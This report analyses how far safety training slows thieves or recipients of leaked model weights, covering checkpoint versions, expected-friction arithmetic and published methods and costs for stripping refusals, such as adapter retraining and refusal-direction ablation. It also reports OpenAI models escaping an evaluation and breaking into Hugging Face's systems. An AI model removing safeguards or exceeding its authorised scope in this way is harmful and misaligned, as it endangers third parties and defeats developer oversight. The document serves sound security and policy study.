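# Which holders of stolen or leaked model weights are slowed by safety training

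## What does safety training put into the weights, and what stays behind with the owner?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns during training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, converts text into numbers and performs a long series of calculations on them to predict the text that comes next. The weights are the multipliers in those calculations, and the architecture specifies the order in which they are used. Someone who has both can run the model without an account with the developer, and the developer does not see what that person asks.

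Weights cost far more to make than to copy. In a study of how to protect them, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The finished weights of a frontier model, meaning one that matches or beats the best of its time, fit in a few terabytes. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which such a model had leaked irreversibly, and pointed to press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (December 2026) that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better.

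Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with a weapon or a cyberattack. That training changes the weights, so a stolen copy includes it. But whoever has the copy can retrain or edit the weights until the refusals stop. The value of safety training after a theft therefore depends on who has the copy and how much the refusals hinder them.

### How a model learns to refuse

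Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs trillions of word fragments through the model and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence suggesting that models pick up most of their core knowledge at this stage. The resulting base model does little except continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write four more questions in the same style. The developer has not yet trained it to refuse requests.

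Instruction training comes next. The developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers. Often, people or other models also judge which of two answers is better, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. If the developer stops there, the result is a helpful-only model, which follows instructions and has not been trained to refuse harmful ones.

Safety training uses much the same methods, but with harmful requests. The developer rewards a refusal, or a reply that helps only with the harmless part, and the weights shift until refusing becomes the likely response to such requests. The refusals come from the same adjustable numbers as everything else the model does, so there is no separate component that a holder could simply delete, and nothing locks the refusals in place.

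Laboratories do not always keep these stages apart. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports how the company tested those models, says that post-training follows pretraining and aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the company's stated values. Anthropic saves copies of the weights during training, usually called checkpoints, and also has a helpful-only version. That label is a little loose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, describes its helpful-only variant as having "reduced safety training", so the variant may still refuse some requests.

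### The knowledge under the refusal

A model that refuses to explain something usually still contains the information. Safety training rewards a different reply to the request and does not particularly reward losing the information. Developers mostly would not want to remove it, because the chemistry behind a poison also comes up in many exam questions. Deliberate removal is also hard. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which it was difficult to remove or substantially change knowledge that a model had already absorbed.

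Developers' own testing relies on this gap between what a model will do and what it can do. Anthropic tested the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 to find out whether the model could run a covert influence campaign, and it fell well short of running one autonomously. The fully trained model refused the tasks, so its answers could not have shown whether it was capable of them. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 did better, scoring in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and used simulated targets rather than people.

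These tests measure the ability of a version that the developer trained with its own data and staff. An outsider who strips the refusals from a finished model might end up with a less capable one, and how much ability survives has to be measured separately.

One way to leave less dangerous knowledge in the weights is to keep dangerous material out of pretraining. Casper and colleagues judge the evidence favourable for filtering out whole scientific or technical domains, but unfavourable for using filtering to produce a tendency such as refusing harmful requests. They also note an unsuccessful attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Each model therefore has to be checked separately to determine whether it lacks the knowledge or has only been trained not to reveal it. For most dangerous subjects, the developer has published too little about its filtering for an outsider to tell.

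### What the copy carries and what it leaves behind

A commercial model's safeguards include more than its trained refusals. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, separates protections built into a model from tools that developers put around it and from procedures such as checking who the customers are. If the model is stolen, only the built-in protections go with it.

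GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is a useful example because OpenAI has described its protections layer by layer. It is the company's first model at the level it calls Critical for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers (separate programs that screen for signs of abuse), later detection and disruption of abusive users, live monitoring of the model's own actions, and limits on who may use its most advanced cyber functions. The table shows which of these a thief who copied only the weights would have.

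| Part of Astra's protection | Where it sits | Does a stolen copy have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful cyber requests | Weights | Yes |
| Tendency to respect restrictions and stay within authorised scope | Weights | Yes, but the holder now sets the scope |
| Stricter refusals for users flagged as high risk | Tendency in the weights, flag in OpenAI's systems | The tendency without the flag |
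| Classifiers for cyber abuse | OpenAI's systems | No |
| Detection and disruption of abusive users | OpenAI's staff and systems | No |
| Monitoring that stops unauthorised actions | OpenAI's systems | No |
| Limits on access to advanced cyber functions | OpenAI's access program | No |

The third row differs from the others because the behaviour is in the weights but the trigger comes from what OpenAI knows about the account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained Astra to apply a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as potentially high risk. A thief has no account and is unlikely to flag himself, so he would presumably meet the looser boundary meant for ordinary customers.

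OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refuses 59%. This is a large improvement against people who can only prompt the model, but it is little evidence of how well the refusals would hold up against people who can change the model, because a short period of retraining may remove refusals that withstand every known jailbreak prompt.

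Anthropic's products draw the same line more clearly, because the company sells one model under two names. In the newest case, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents Fable as the version for everyone, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos as the same underlying model for organisations that apply for access. When Fable's classifiers block a request in either field, an older Claude model answers instead (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). This switching happens outside the weights, which are the same for both products, so anyone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos.

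Mythos 5.1 lacks the additional blocking in high-risk fields, but it still has its trained refusals, and a stolen copy would have them too. Anthropic's system card for the 5.1 models reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. The card also describes the model at one point as having "no safeguards", which can mislead. Anthropic reasoned similarly about trained behavior when it launched the first pair in June 2026. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, it used its alignment results for Mythos 5, which cover cooperation with misuse, as a guide to Fable 5, on the ground that the two were one model.

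Some of the refusals a customer sees depend on instructions outside the weights. Developers usually put these instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own website, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A thief can replace that prompt or leave it out. The refusals trained into the weights also vary between releases. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without the extra protections it has in production, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. A product's safety record is therefore a poor guide to the safety of its stolen weights, and probably makes them look safer than they are.

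### Control after the copy is gone

An owner can roll back a model that it still hosts. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI had published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Halting downloads would have slowed that model's spread, but OpenAI could not have rolled back the copies already on other people's machines.

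Owners can also withdraw a model. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a software vendor's documentation page, records that access to both models stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive. Anyone with a private copy of the weights could have kept using them. Later patches don't reach stolen copies either. If OpenAI's response team finds a new jailbreak and trains the next version to resist it, the stolen version stays unchanged.

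In a joint paper addressed to businesses that run published models themselves, Microsoft and NVIDIA write that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once others have the weights (quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026). A holder could install his own classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute thinks such tools are worth shipping with published models because they guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, but it also calls them trivial to disable. A thief who wants the model for an attack has no reason to install them.

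### Thieves, recipients and holders

A "holder" is either a thief, who takes the weights from their owner, or a recipient, who gets a copy from someone else, perhaps from the thief or from a public link several steps later. Thieves need abilities that recipients don't, because breaking into a frontier developer takes resources that few have, while downloading a leaked file may take only time and enough disk space.

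Someone who steals access to a model does not hold its weights. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that Symantec, a security company, caught attackers who hunt for exposed AI services and run their own work through them at the victim's expense. Using other people's services also spares the attackers the bans that a provider would impose on their own accounts. But the victim can close the connection or cancel the key, which leaves the attackers without the model.

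Most of what researchers know about holders comes from open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and modify. People who download these models are technically in the same position as someone who receives stolen weights, because they have the file and the developer no longer controls it. Experiments on open-weight models are the closest available evidence of what could happen to a stolen model, though the stolen model may be larger and built differently.

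### Friction

Casper and colleagues concede that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this difficult. "Friction" refers to how difficult it is, and it has four measures.

Money is what the holder spends on computing, data and labour to remove the refusals. Time is how long the holder takes, after getting the weights, to produce a model that complies. Skill is the minimum expertise needed to remove the refusals, whether the holder has it, hires it or gets it from a published method. Capability lost is how much worse the altered model performs at the work the holder wants from it.

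These measures should be reported separately because holders can trade some of them against each other. A rich organisation can save time by hiring skilled people, and a poor one can avoid that expense by waiting for someone to post a copy with the safety training removed. Lost capability is harder to recover and affects every later use of the model, though the loss may be close to zero. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that retraining, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance on tasks.

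Friction here means only the extra burden that safety training adds. It excludes the cost of stealing the weights and the cost of the machines needed to run the model, because a holder would face both even if the model had never learned to refuse anything. The same burden can stop a lone amateur yet be too small for an intelligence service to notice in its budget.

A safeguard matters here only if it slows someone who could plausibly hold the weights. Refusals quite possibly give the most trouble to people who will never get access to a frontier model, and the least to those who can steal one. But leaks also give the weights to people who could not have stolen them.

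## Which version of the model does a thief get?

A developer saves many sets of weights for a single model, from different stages of training and for different uses, and some refuse far more than others. How much safety training slows a holder therefore depends partly on which version the thief copied. A holder of the released version has refusals to remove, but someone with a version that never learned to refuse can skip that work, and the published removal costs do not apply to him.

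### Why developers keep several versions

Each stage of training starts from a saved copy, or checkpoint, of the model from the stage before. A developer that wants to try another way of teaching the model to follow instructions goes back to the base model instead of repeating pretraining. Checkpoints also let engineers restart after a hardware failure and check how the model has changed during training. Anthropic's published test results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 come from the final checkpoints unless the company notes otherwise.

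Developers also train several models from related starting points. In its technical report on a July 2026 incident, OpenAI mentions an internal model from the same family as Astra, "a distinct model with different post-training". OpenAI notes that post-training shapes much of a model's behaviour, so two members of one family could differ a good deal in what they refuse.

Helpful-only versions exist mainly for testing, as in Anthropic's influence-campaign tests. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for the first Fable and Mythos models also includes an audit of a helpful-only version's behaviour, in the section on whether the model might deliberately underperform on tests of its dangerous abilities.

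Anthropic also had external evaluators test different iterations of the 5.1 models, "with harmlessness training, without it, or both". Staff and outside testers therefore use the helpful-only version in the weeks before a release, and Anthropic has to load it onto machines for them. The company has not said whether it keeps that version after the release, or for how long.

A thief who found a file labelled "helpful-only" might still have to remove some refusals, because Anthropic uses the label for versions with reduced safety training as well as for versions with none.

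### Reduced refusals in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI has given the clearest public evidence that a leading developer runs models with weakened refusals. In July 2026, its models escaped an internal test of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In a statement first published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, "all with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". It had also switched off the classifiers that screen customers' requests, to estimate the most the models could do.

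Nobody stole weights in this incident, but it shows that people inside a developer routinely use versions that refuse less than the product. These versions run on research machines and are sometimes of models the public has never seen.

OpenAI has not explained how it reduced the refusals. It may have trained a checkpoint to refuse less, in which case anyone who copied that file would start with weaker refusals. Or it may have changed the instructions and settings around the ordinary weights, in which case a copy would refuse as much as the product does. In the later technical report, OpenAI writes that the GPT-5.6 agents "were configured to run in evaluations", without classifiers and with reduced safeguards, and that the models lacked the system prompts used in production. This wording slightly favors the second explanation, but it could also describe a separate checkpoint.

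OpenAI describes the unreleased model as a research prototype that it never meant to release and that only a small number of its staff used. A developer has less reason to give such a prototype full safety training, since no customer will use it. If developers do give prototypes less safety training, a company's most capable weights could sometimes be among those with the weakest refusals.

### One model under two names

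Fable and Mythos share one set of weights and differ only in the safeguards around it, so a thief would get the same model from either one. Claude Security, a code vulnerability scanner open to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers, also runs on Mythos 5.1, so the same weights serve three products.

At launch, Anthropic planned to limit Fable 5's help with building frontier AI models without telling the user. The blogger thezvi recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the methods included rewriting the user's prompt and applying steering vectors, and that the company dropped the plan within 48 hours after heavy criticism. A steering vector is a set of numbers that the operator adds to the model's internal calculations while it runs, to push its answers in some direction. The operator can store it separately from the weights and leave them unchanged. So even under the original plan,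 a thief who copied only the weights could have ended up with neither intervention.

The weights without safety training are in the helpful-only version and the earlier checkpoints, and no customer receives those under any name.

### Where the copies are

The systems that answer customers hold the released version of the model. RAND points out that a commercial model has to be available online, which limits how far its owner can isolate it. A thief who reached these systems would probably get safety-trained weights. He might find more than one set, since Fable passes some requests to an older Opus model that Anthropic also has to keep running, but that model is also a released one with its own refusals.

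It is harder to predict which version a thief would get from research and evaluation machines. Staff there compare checkpoints, test helpful-only versions and train new variants, so base, helpful-only and safety-trained weights may all be present. RAND includes "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among its 38 ways of attacking a developer's weights, and groups it with methods that bypass the main security system. RAND's worry is that the extra copy is easier to reach than the original. The copy may also have fewer refusals, because people often make one to do something the released version cannot do.

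OpenAI's clean-up after the July incident shows how scattered such copies can be. The company reported that it had locked down the weights of the research model's family by 23 July. It was searching for every copy, with help from outside experts and oversight from its board's safety committee, but it still found another, little-used checkpoint of the same family, which it shut down on 29 July. It also moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the copies from their "original research locations". Copies of an older model that nobody is looking for could be harder to account for.

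Partners that might hold the weights are either cloud companies or outside testers. A cloud company that runs a model for its own customers may hold the weights, normally those of the released version. RAND's list includes this case under vendors with access to information. Anthropic's external evaluators have worked with versions that lacked harmlessness training, but they could have done so over a connection to Anthropic's machines, without ever holding the file. It isn't clear from the company's system cards whether any of them held it. If a tester did, a security team other than the developer's would be guarding a version without refusals.

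Like the testers, the vetted organisations that use Mythos face looser safeguards than the public does. But an intruder in their systems would ordinarily get only their access to the model, which Anthropic can cut off.

An insider may be able to choose which version to steal. Whatever their motives and skills, employees who know the names of the checkpoints and can read the files have little reason to take one trained to refuse harmful requests. RAND lists "organizationally approved access" as a separate attack route, and the experts it interviewed broadly agreed that insiders were a significant risk. But employees can choose only among the files they have permission to read. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require open-ended permission to read the full weights, so a developer could let many people run the helpful-only version but let very few copy it.

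An outside intruder usually has less choice and less information than an insider. Two checkpoints of one model can have the same size and structure, so he may not know which he has until he runs it. He may also take whatever he can reach before someone notices. The place of the theft is therefore a fair guide to which version an outsider took, but a poor guide to which version an insider took.

### What the holder of a base model still has to do

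The holder of a base model has no refusal training to remove, but he has to do the instruction training himself, because the developer has not yet trained the model to answer requests. For a simple task he may get by with less, for example by starting each prompt with a few worked examples so that the most likely continuation is another answer in the same form. Such prompting works badly for long jobs in which the model has to use tools, check its results and keep going.

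Someone who holds only the base checkpoint also lacks whatever else the developer taught the model after pretraining. OpenAI's research prototype was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI says it trained the prototype for persistence and for working with other agents. Someone who stole the base checkpoint of a model like that would have to reproduce such training or do without it.

For *TAMPERBENCH*, a benchmark of how well models' safeguards survive retraining and editing, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) read up to ten answers to harmful requests from each of several models, before and after retraining. The smallest Llama 3 base model, with one billion weights, at first answered none of its ten prompts. In nine cases it only continued the text of the request, and the tenth output was incoherent. After retraining, it replied to eight, though in five of those it continued the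 prompt first. The base version of Mistral-7B went from five direct replies and four incoherent ones to nine direct replies. A single round of retraining therefore taught these models both to answer requests and to answer harmful ones, though replying to one question is much less than a full assistant can do.

In the same check, the base version of Qwen3-4B refused four of the ten requests before any retraining. Hossain and colleagues do not explain why. The model's pretraining text may have included conversations in which other chatbots refused requests. Ten prompts give only a rough refusal rate, but the result is a reason not to assume that base models never refuse.

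Hossain and colleagues tested whether a post-trained model is harder to misuse than its base version once someone has retrained both, and got opposite answers for the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They scored each model's responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for responses that complied more fully, in more detail and more convincingly. The table shows average scores across several attempts to strip the safeguards. These scores come from the one of their two automated graders for which they give figures at every model size.

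| Model | Base version after tampering | Post-trained version after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Post-training left the model somewhat less harmful after tampering in the Qwen3 family, but more harmful in the Llama 3 family. The other grader's scores showed the same pattern.

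The reasons for the gap between post-trained and base versions also differ by model. At four billion weights, the post-trained Qwen3 model still refused 15% of harmful requests after tampering, against 9% for the base version, and its answers were a little vaguer and less convincing. At eight billion, the two Qwen3 versions refused almost equally often, and most of the remaining gap came from the quality of their answers. The two Llama 3 versions with eight billion weights refused equally often, but the post-trained one scored higher because its answers were slightly better, as one would expect from a model that had already learned to follow instructions.

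The sizes of these gaps are more useful than their directions to someone comparing a stolen base model with a stolen finished one. Hossain and colleagues compared the two versions only up to eight billion weights, and at that size the gap is 0.03 either way. They also tampered with models of 32 and 70 billion weights, but not with the base versions. These results provide no evidence that refusals learned in post-training offer much lasting resistance, and no basis for predicting which way the gap would go for a frontier model.

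Post-training teaches a model both to follow instructions and to refuse, so comparing a base model with a finished one mixes the two effects, and comparing more such pairs would not separate them. To isolate the effect of safety training, someone would have to tamper with the helpful-only and safety-trained versions of the same model. The developers have both versions but little reason to publish such a test.

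### The expected friction of a stolen copy

Removal costs apply only to copies that have refusals to remove. Before a theft, when nobody knows which version the thief will get, the cost has to be weighted by the chance that it arises. In the simplest case:

expected friction = chance that the copy is safety-trained × cost of removing the refusals

Suppose removal costs $10,000. That figure is invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and the probabilities in the table are also illustrative. No developer has published the numbers needed for an estimate.

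| Where the copy comes from | Version likely found there | Illustrative chance that it is safety-trained | Expected friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems serving the public | Released version | 95% | $9,500 |
| A partner that hosts the model | Released version | 90% | $9,000 |
| Research and evaluation machines | A mixture | 50% | $5,000 |
| An insider free to choose | Whichever suits him | 10% | $1,000 |

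An analyst who does not know where the theft will happen also has to weight each place by how likely a theft is there. If 40% of thefts came from public serving systems, 10% from partners, 40% from research machines and 10% from insiders, the expected friction would be $3,800 + $900 + $2,000 + $100, or $6,800. If only one in five copies on research machines were safety-trained, the total would fall to $5,600.

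The estimate needs a separate term for versions with reduced refusals. If half the copies on research machines are fully safety-trained, a fifth have reduced refusals that cost half as much to remove, and the rest have none, the expected friction for those machines is $5,000 + $1,000, or $6,000. The reduced-refusal term is the most uncertain because OpenAI's account of its tests leaves open whether the company changed only the settings, in which case that term would be zero.

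To work out which thieves safety training stops, it is better to consider the chance of getting the safety-trained version separately from the cost it imposes. If the chance is 50% and the cost is $10,000, the average is $5,000, but no thief pays that. Half pay $10,000 and half pay nothing. Safety training then stops an amateur who can't raise $10,000 half the time, and never stops a holder who would barely notice the expense. The same reasoning applies to time, skill and lost capability.

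A thief who takes several checkpoints is slowed less, on average, than one who takes a single checkpoint, because he can use whichever refuses least. If each of three checkpoints had an independent 50% chance of being safety-trained, all three would be safety-trained only one time in eight, and the expected friction would drop from $5,000 with one checkpoint to $1,250 with three. Files stored in one place often belong to the same project, so real checkpoints are unlikely to be independent and the true drop would probably be smaller.

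When a thief publishes stolen weights, everyone who downloads them gets the same version. If that happens to be the helpful-only version, safety training doesn't slow any of these recipients, even those with little money or skill.

The holder of a base model pays nothing to strip refusals, assuming it has none, but has to pay for instruction training. If that training cost $30,000 in the example, he would be $20,000 worse off than someone who stole the finished model and spent $10,000 removing its refusals. His friction would still be zero, because friction counts only what safety training adds. A thief who could choose between the two might sensibly take the finished model, even though it refuses.

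Developers have not disclosed several facts needed to turn these illustrations into estimates, including how many copies of each version they store, how long they keep helpful-only checkpoints, and whether they guard those checkpoints as closely as the released weights. Outsiders often don't know even basic facts about the model. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Mythos 5's number of weights, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

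Because a probability cannot exceed one, uncertainty about which version was stolen can lower the expected cost of removing refusals but cannot raise it above the cost for a fully safety-trained copy. If that cost is small compared with what a holder can spend, it makes little difference to him which version the thief found.

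## What does it cost to remove refusals?

The best-known published prices for removing a model's refusals are under $200, and the more recent ones are under $3. Nearly all are for models with 70 billion weights or fewer. A frontier model takes up a few terabytes and probably has more than a trillion weights, so the published prices are for much smaller models than the ones a thief would most want.

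Researchers remove refusals mainly by retraining the model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, or by editing the weights so that the model no longer forms an internal signal associated with refusing. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) and *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reported the price of retraining models published by Meta. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) extended this work to Meta's next generation of models. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) introduced the weight edit. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models but gave no price.

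In the table, an adapter is a small set of added weights that the researchers train instead of the whole model. "Attack success" is the share of harmful requests that the model tries to fulfil. "Harmfulness" is the 0 to 1 score that Hossain and colleagues use in TAMPERBENCH.

| Model | Source | Method | Money or time | Data | Outcome | Capability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat, 13 billion weights | Gade and colleagues, 2023 | Adapter | Under $200 | About 18,000 question-answer pairs | Safety training effectively undone | General capabilities kept |
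| Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion | Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | Adapter | Under $200, one GPU | About 5,000 pairs | Refusals fell from 78.9% to 0.5% | None found on two benchmarks |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Volkov, 2024 | Adapter | 5 minutes, under $0.50 | Sets of about 5,000 and 18,000 pairs | Attack success on chemical and biological requests rose from 4% to 96% | Maths score fell from 76% to 68%, little change elsewhere |
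| Llama 3, 70 billion | Volkov, 2024 | Adapter | 45 minutes, under $2.50 | Same sets | Same measure rose from 7% to 96% | Maths score fell from 92% to 87%, little change elsewhere |
| 13 chat models, 1.8 to 72 billion | Arditi and colleagues, 2024 | Refusal-direction ablation | No price, no retraining | A few hundred requests, no harmful answers | Attack success of 61% to 80% in six models without a system prompt | Minimal |
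| gpt-oss-120b | Wallace and colleagues, 2025 | Further training that rewards compliance | No price | Not disclosed | Refusals near 0% | Benchmark scores maintained |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025 | Retraining of a compressed copy | No price, eight GPUs | 51 examples | Compliance rose from under 5% to as much as 95% across the Llama 3 family | Knowledge kept, answers somewhat worse |
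| 21 models, up to 8 billion | Hossain and colleagues, 2026 | Nine attacks | No price, 40 trials per attack and model | Varied | Harmfulness above 0.74 in every model | Limited to 10% by design |
| Qwen3, 32 billion, and Llama 3, 70 billion | Hossain and colleagues, 2026 | Adapter | No price, 30 trials | 64 examples | Harmfulness of 0.86 and 0.93 | Not given with the scores |

The $200 figure is an upper limit, so actual spending may have been well below it. The dollar amounts are mainly for computing and do not appear to include wages.

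### From $200 to a few dollars

Meta put a lot of work into Llama 2-Chat's safety training before releasing the model in 2023. Gade and colleagues undid that training in the version with 13 billion weights. Lermen and colleagues undid it in the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, on a budget of less than $200 per model, including the rental of a single GPU.

To measure the result, Lermen and colleagues assembled 783 harmful requests on subjects such as hacking, weapons and harassment. The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 618 of them. The altered model refused four, according to a person who read every reply. The team did not publish its training data or exact methods, but it acknowledged that others might try to repeat the work.

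A year later, Volkov removed refusals from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in five minutes and from the 70-billion-parameter model in 45. Newer methods cut those times to one minute and 30 minutes. On a free cloud service, the 8-billion model took half an hour. The maximum cost fell from $200 for the earlier 70-billion model to $2.50 for the Llama 3 one, a factor of 80. Both figures are upper bounds, so the actual drop could be larger or smaller.

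Volkov also describes a longer trend, from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The 2022 figure is an estimate based on instruction training, not a measurement of removing refusals. Stanford's Alpaca project spent 24 GPU-hours teaching a 7-billion-weight model to follow instructions, and scaling that up to 65 billion weights gives a little over 200 GPU-hours. The 2023 figure rests on private communication about the BadLlama work.

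The trend is across models with similar exam scores, whatever their size. Llama 3 with eight billion weights scores about as high on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, as Meta's first Llama model with 65 billion. The fall from 200 hours to five minutes is 2,400-fold, but about a factor of eight comes from the smaller model. For models of nearly equal size, the fall is from 24 hours to five minutes, a factor of 288. Someone who has stolen a frontier model benefits only from the reduction at a given size, because he wants to use that model and not a smaller one that performs as well as last year's.

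Better software accounts for much of the rest. Holders can now train adapters on compressed weights that take up a quarter of the memory, and better scheduling of the calculations cut training time roughly eightfold. Volkov expected costs to fall by another factor of two to ten in 2025. At these prices, a further fall would hardly matter to anyone who can afford to run the model.

### Why a few examples are enough

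Early studies removed refusals with thousands of training examples, and later ones did so with 51 or 64. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a 2026 proposal for tiered access to AI, reviews the earlier literature and describes safety training as shallow and reversible with few resources. In one experiment it cites, about 100 examples were enough. In another, training on either a handful of adversarial examples or ordinary harmless data weakened the refusals.

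A few examples are enough to remove refusals because the model already has the knowledge and knows how to answer questions. Retraining only has to make one familiar kind of reply more likely than another. Suppose a model starts its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 99 times out of 100, and the holder wants to change the odds from 99 to 1 against an answer to 99 to 1 in favour. If each training example doubled the odds of answering, 14 examples would be enough. The doubling is invented, but it illustrates how quickly small changes in the same direction add up. Teaching new facts is slower because an example about one fact does little to teach the next, so this few examples could not teach a model chemistry.

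Much of the refusal behaviour seems to depend on how the reply begins. Lermen and colleagues ended each request with the beginning of a compliant answer and left the system prompt empty. The unaltered Llama 2-Chat models then refused only 30% to 50% of requests that they otherwise almost always refused.

The change also has to carry over to requests outside the training set. It does so partly because refusals on different subjects overlap inside the model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a core of internal features shared by many kinds of refusal, along with others that shape how a particular kind of refusal sounds. Retraining that weakens the shared core on 50 requests should also weaken it on thousands of others.

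Harmless retraining usually weakens refusals less than malicious attacks do. For Llama 3 with eight billion weights, Hossain and colleagues found an average harmfulness of 0.35 after harmless retraining, compared with 0.85 across the malicious attacks. A holder who adapts a stolen model for an ordinary purpose may therefore accidentally remove some of its refusals, but would need harmful examples to remove them reliably.

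Small data sets also save labour. One person could probably write or collect 51 examples in a few days, but producing 18,000 would take a team or another model.

### Why an adapter is cheap to train

Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Ordinary retraining adjusts every number in them. A low-rank adapter keeps the original matrix fixed and trains only two long, thin matrices, whose product is added to the original as a correction.

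An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has about 67 million weights. A rank-8 adapter for it consists of two thin matrices, one 8,192 by 8 and the other 8 by 8,192. Together they have about 131,000 weights, or 0.2% of the number in the full matrix.

Training an adapter mainly saves memory. During training, the computer has to store extra numbers for every weight it adjusts, such as how far and in which direction to move it. Volkov cites a figure of more than 780 gigabytes of GPU memory to retrain a model with 65 billion weights in the ordinary way. Lermen and colleagues trained their adapter for a model with 70 billion weights in 70 to 80 gigabytes, which fits on one large GPU. Computing time falls much less than one might expect from the 0.2% figure, because every training example still has to pass through the whole model.

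Because of this restriction, a rank-8 adapter can change a matrix's output along only eight directions. That would seriously limit someone teaching a model a new language, but it is apparently not much of an obstacle to making a model answer requests it used to refuse. Hossain and colleagues found that harmful retraining with adapters was almost as effective as retraining every weight. The average harmfulness across their 21 models was 0.81 with adapters and 0.82 when every weight was retrained.

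Research on harmless tasks provides independent evidence of what the computing costs. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) reports training more than 40,000 sets of weight changes, or adapters. One adapter for a 1.7-billion-weight model took 14.7 seconds to train on an H100, a widely used GPU for AI work. The paper estimates that renting an H100 cost about $2 an hour in December 2025, so that adapter cost less than one cent. Generating the training text for one of the tasks cost about $120, far more than training any single adapter, although the researchers could reuse the text. When the computing needed to remove refusals costs only a few dollars, the examples and labour may likewise be the larger expense.

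### Editing out the refusal signal

A model represents each word fragment in a request as a list of several thousand numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Arditi and colleagues subtracted the average point for harmless requests from the average point for harmful ones, which gave a direction in that space. They found that in each of 13 chat models, one such direction largely controlled whether the model refused.

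Refusal-direction ablation removes the part of the model's internal state that lies along the refusal direction and leaves the rest. In two dimensions, if the state were (3, 4) and the refusal direction ran along the first axis, the edit would leave (0, 4). The holder can also build this change into the weights, so that the model's internal state never has a component along that direction.

When Arditi and colleagues instead added the direction to the models' internal states, the models began to refuse harmless requests. One refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. This is good evidence that the direction helps cause refusals rather than merely accompanying them.

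The edit takes much less computing than retraining. The holder has to run the model on a few hundred requests and do some arithmetic on the results. He also avoids most of the labour of assembling data, because he needs no examples of harmful answers.

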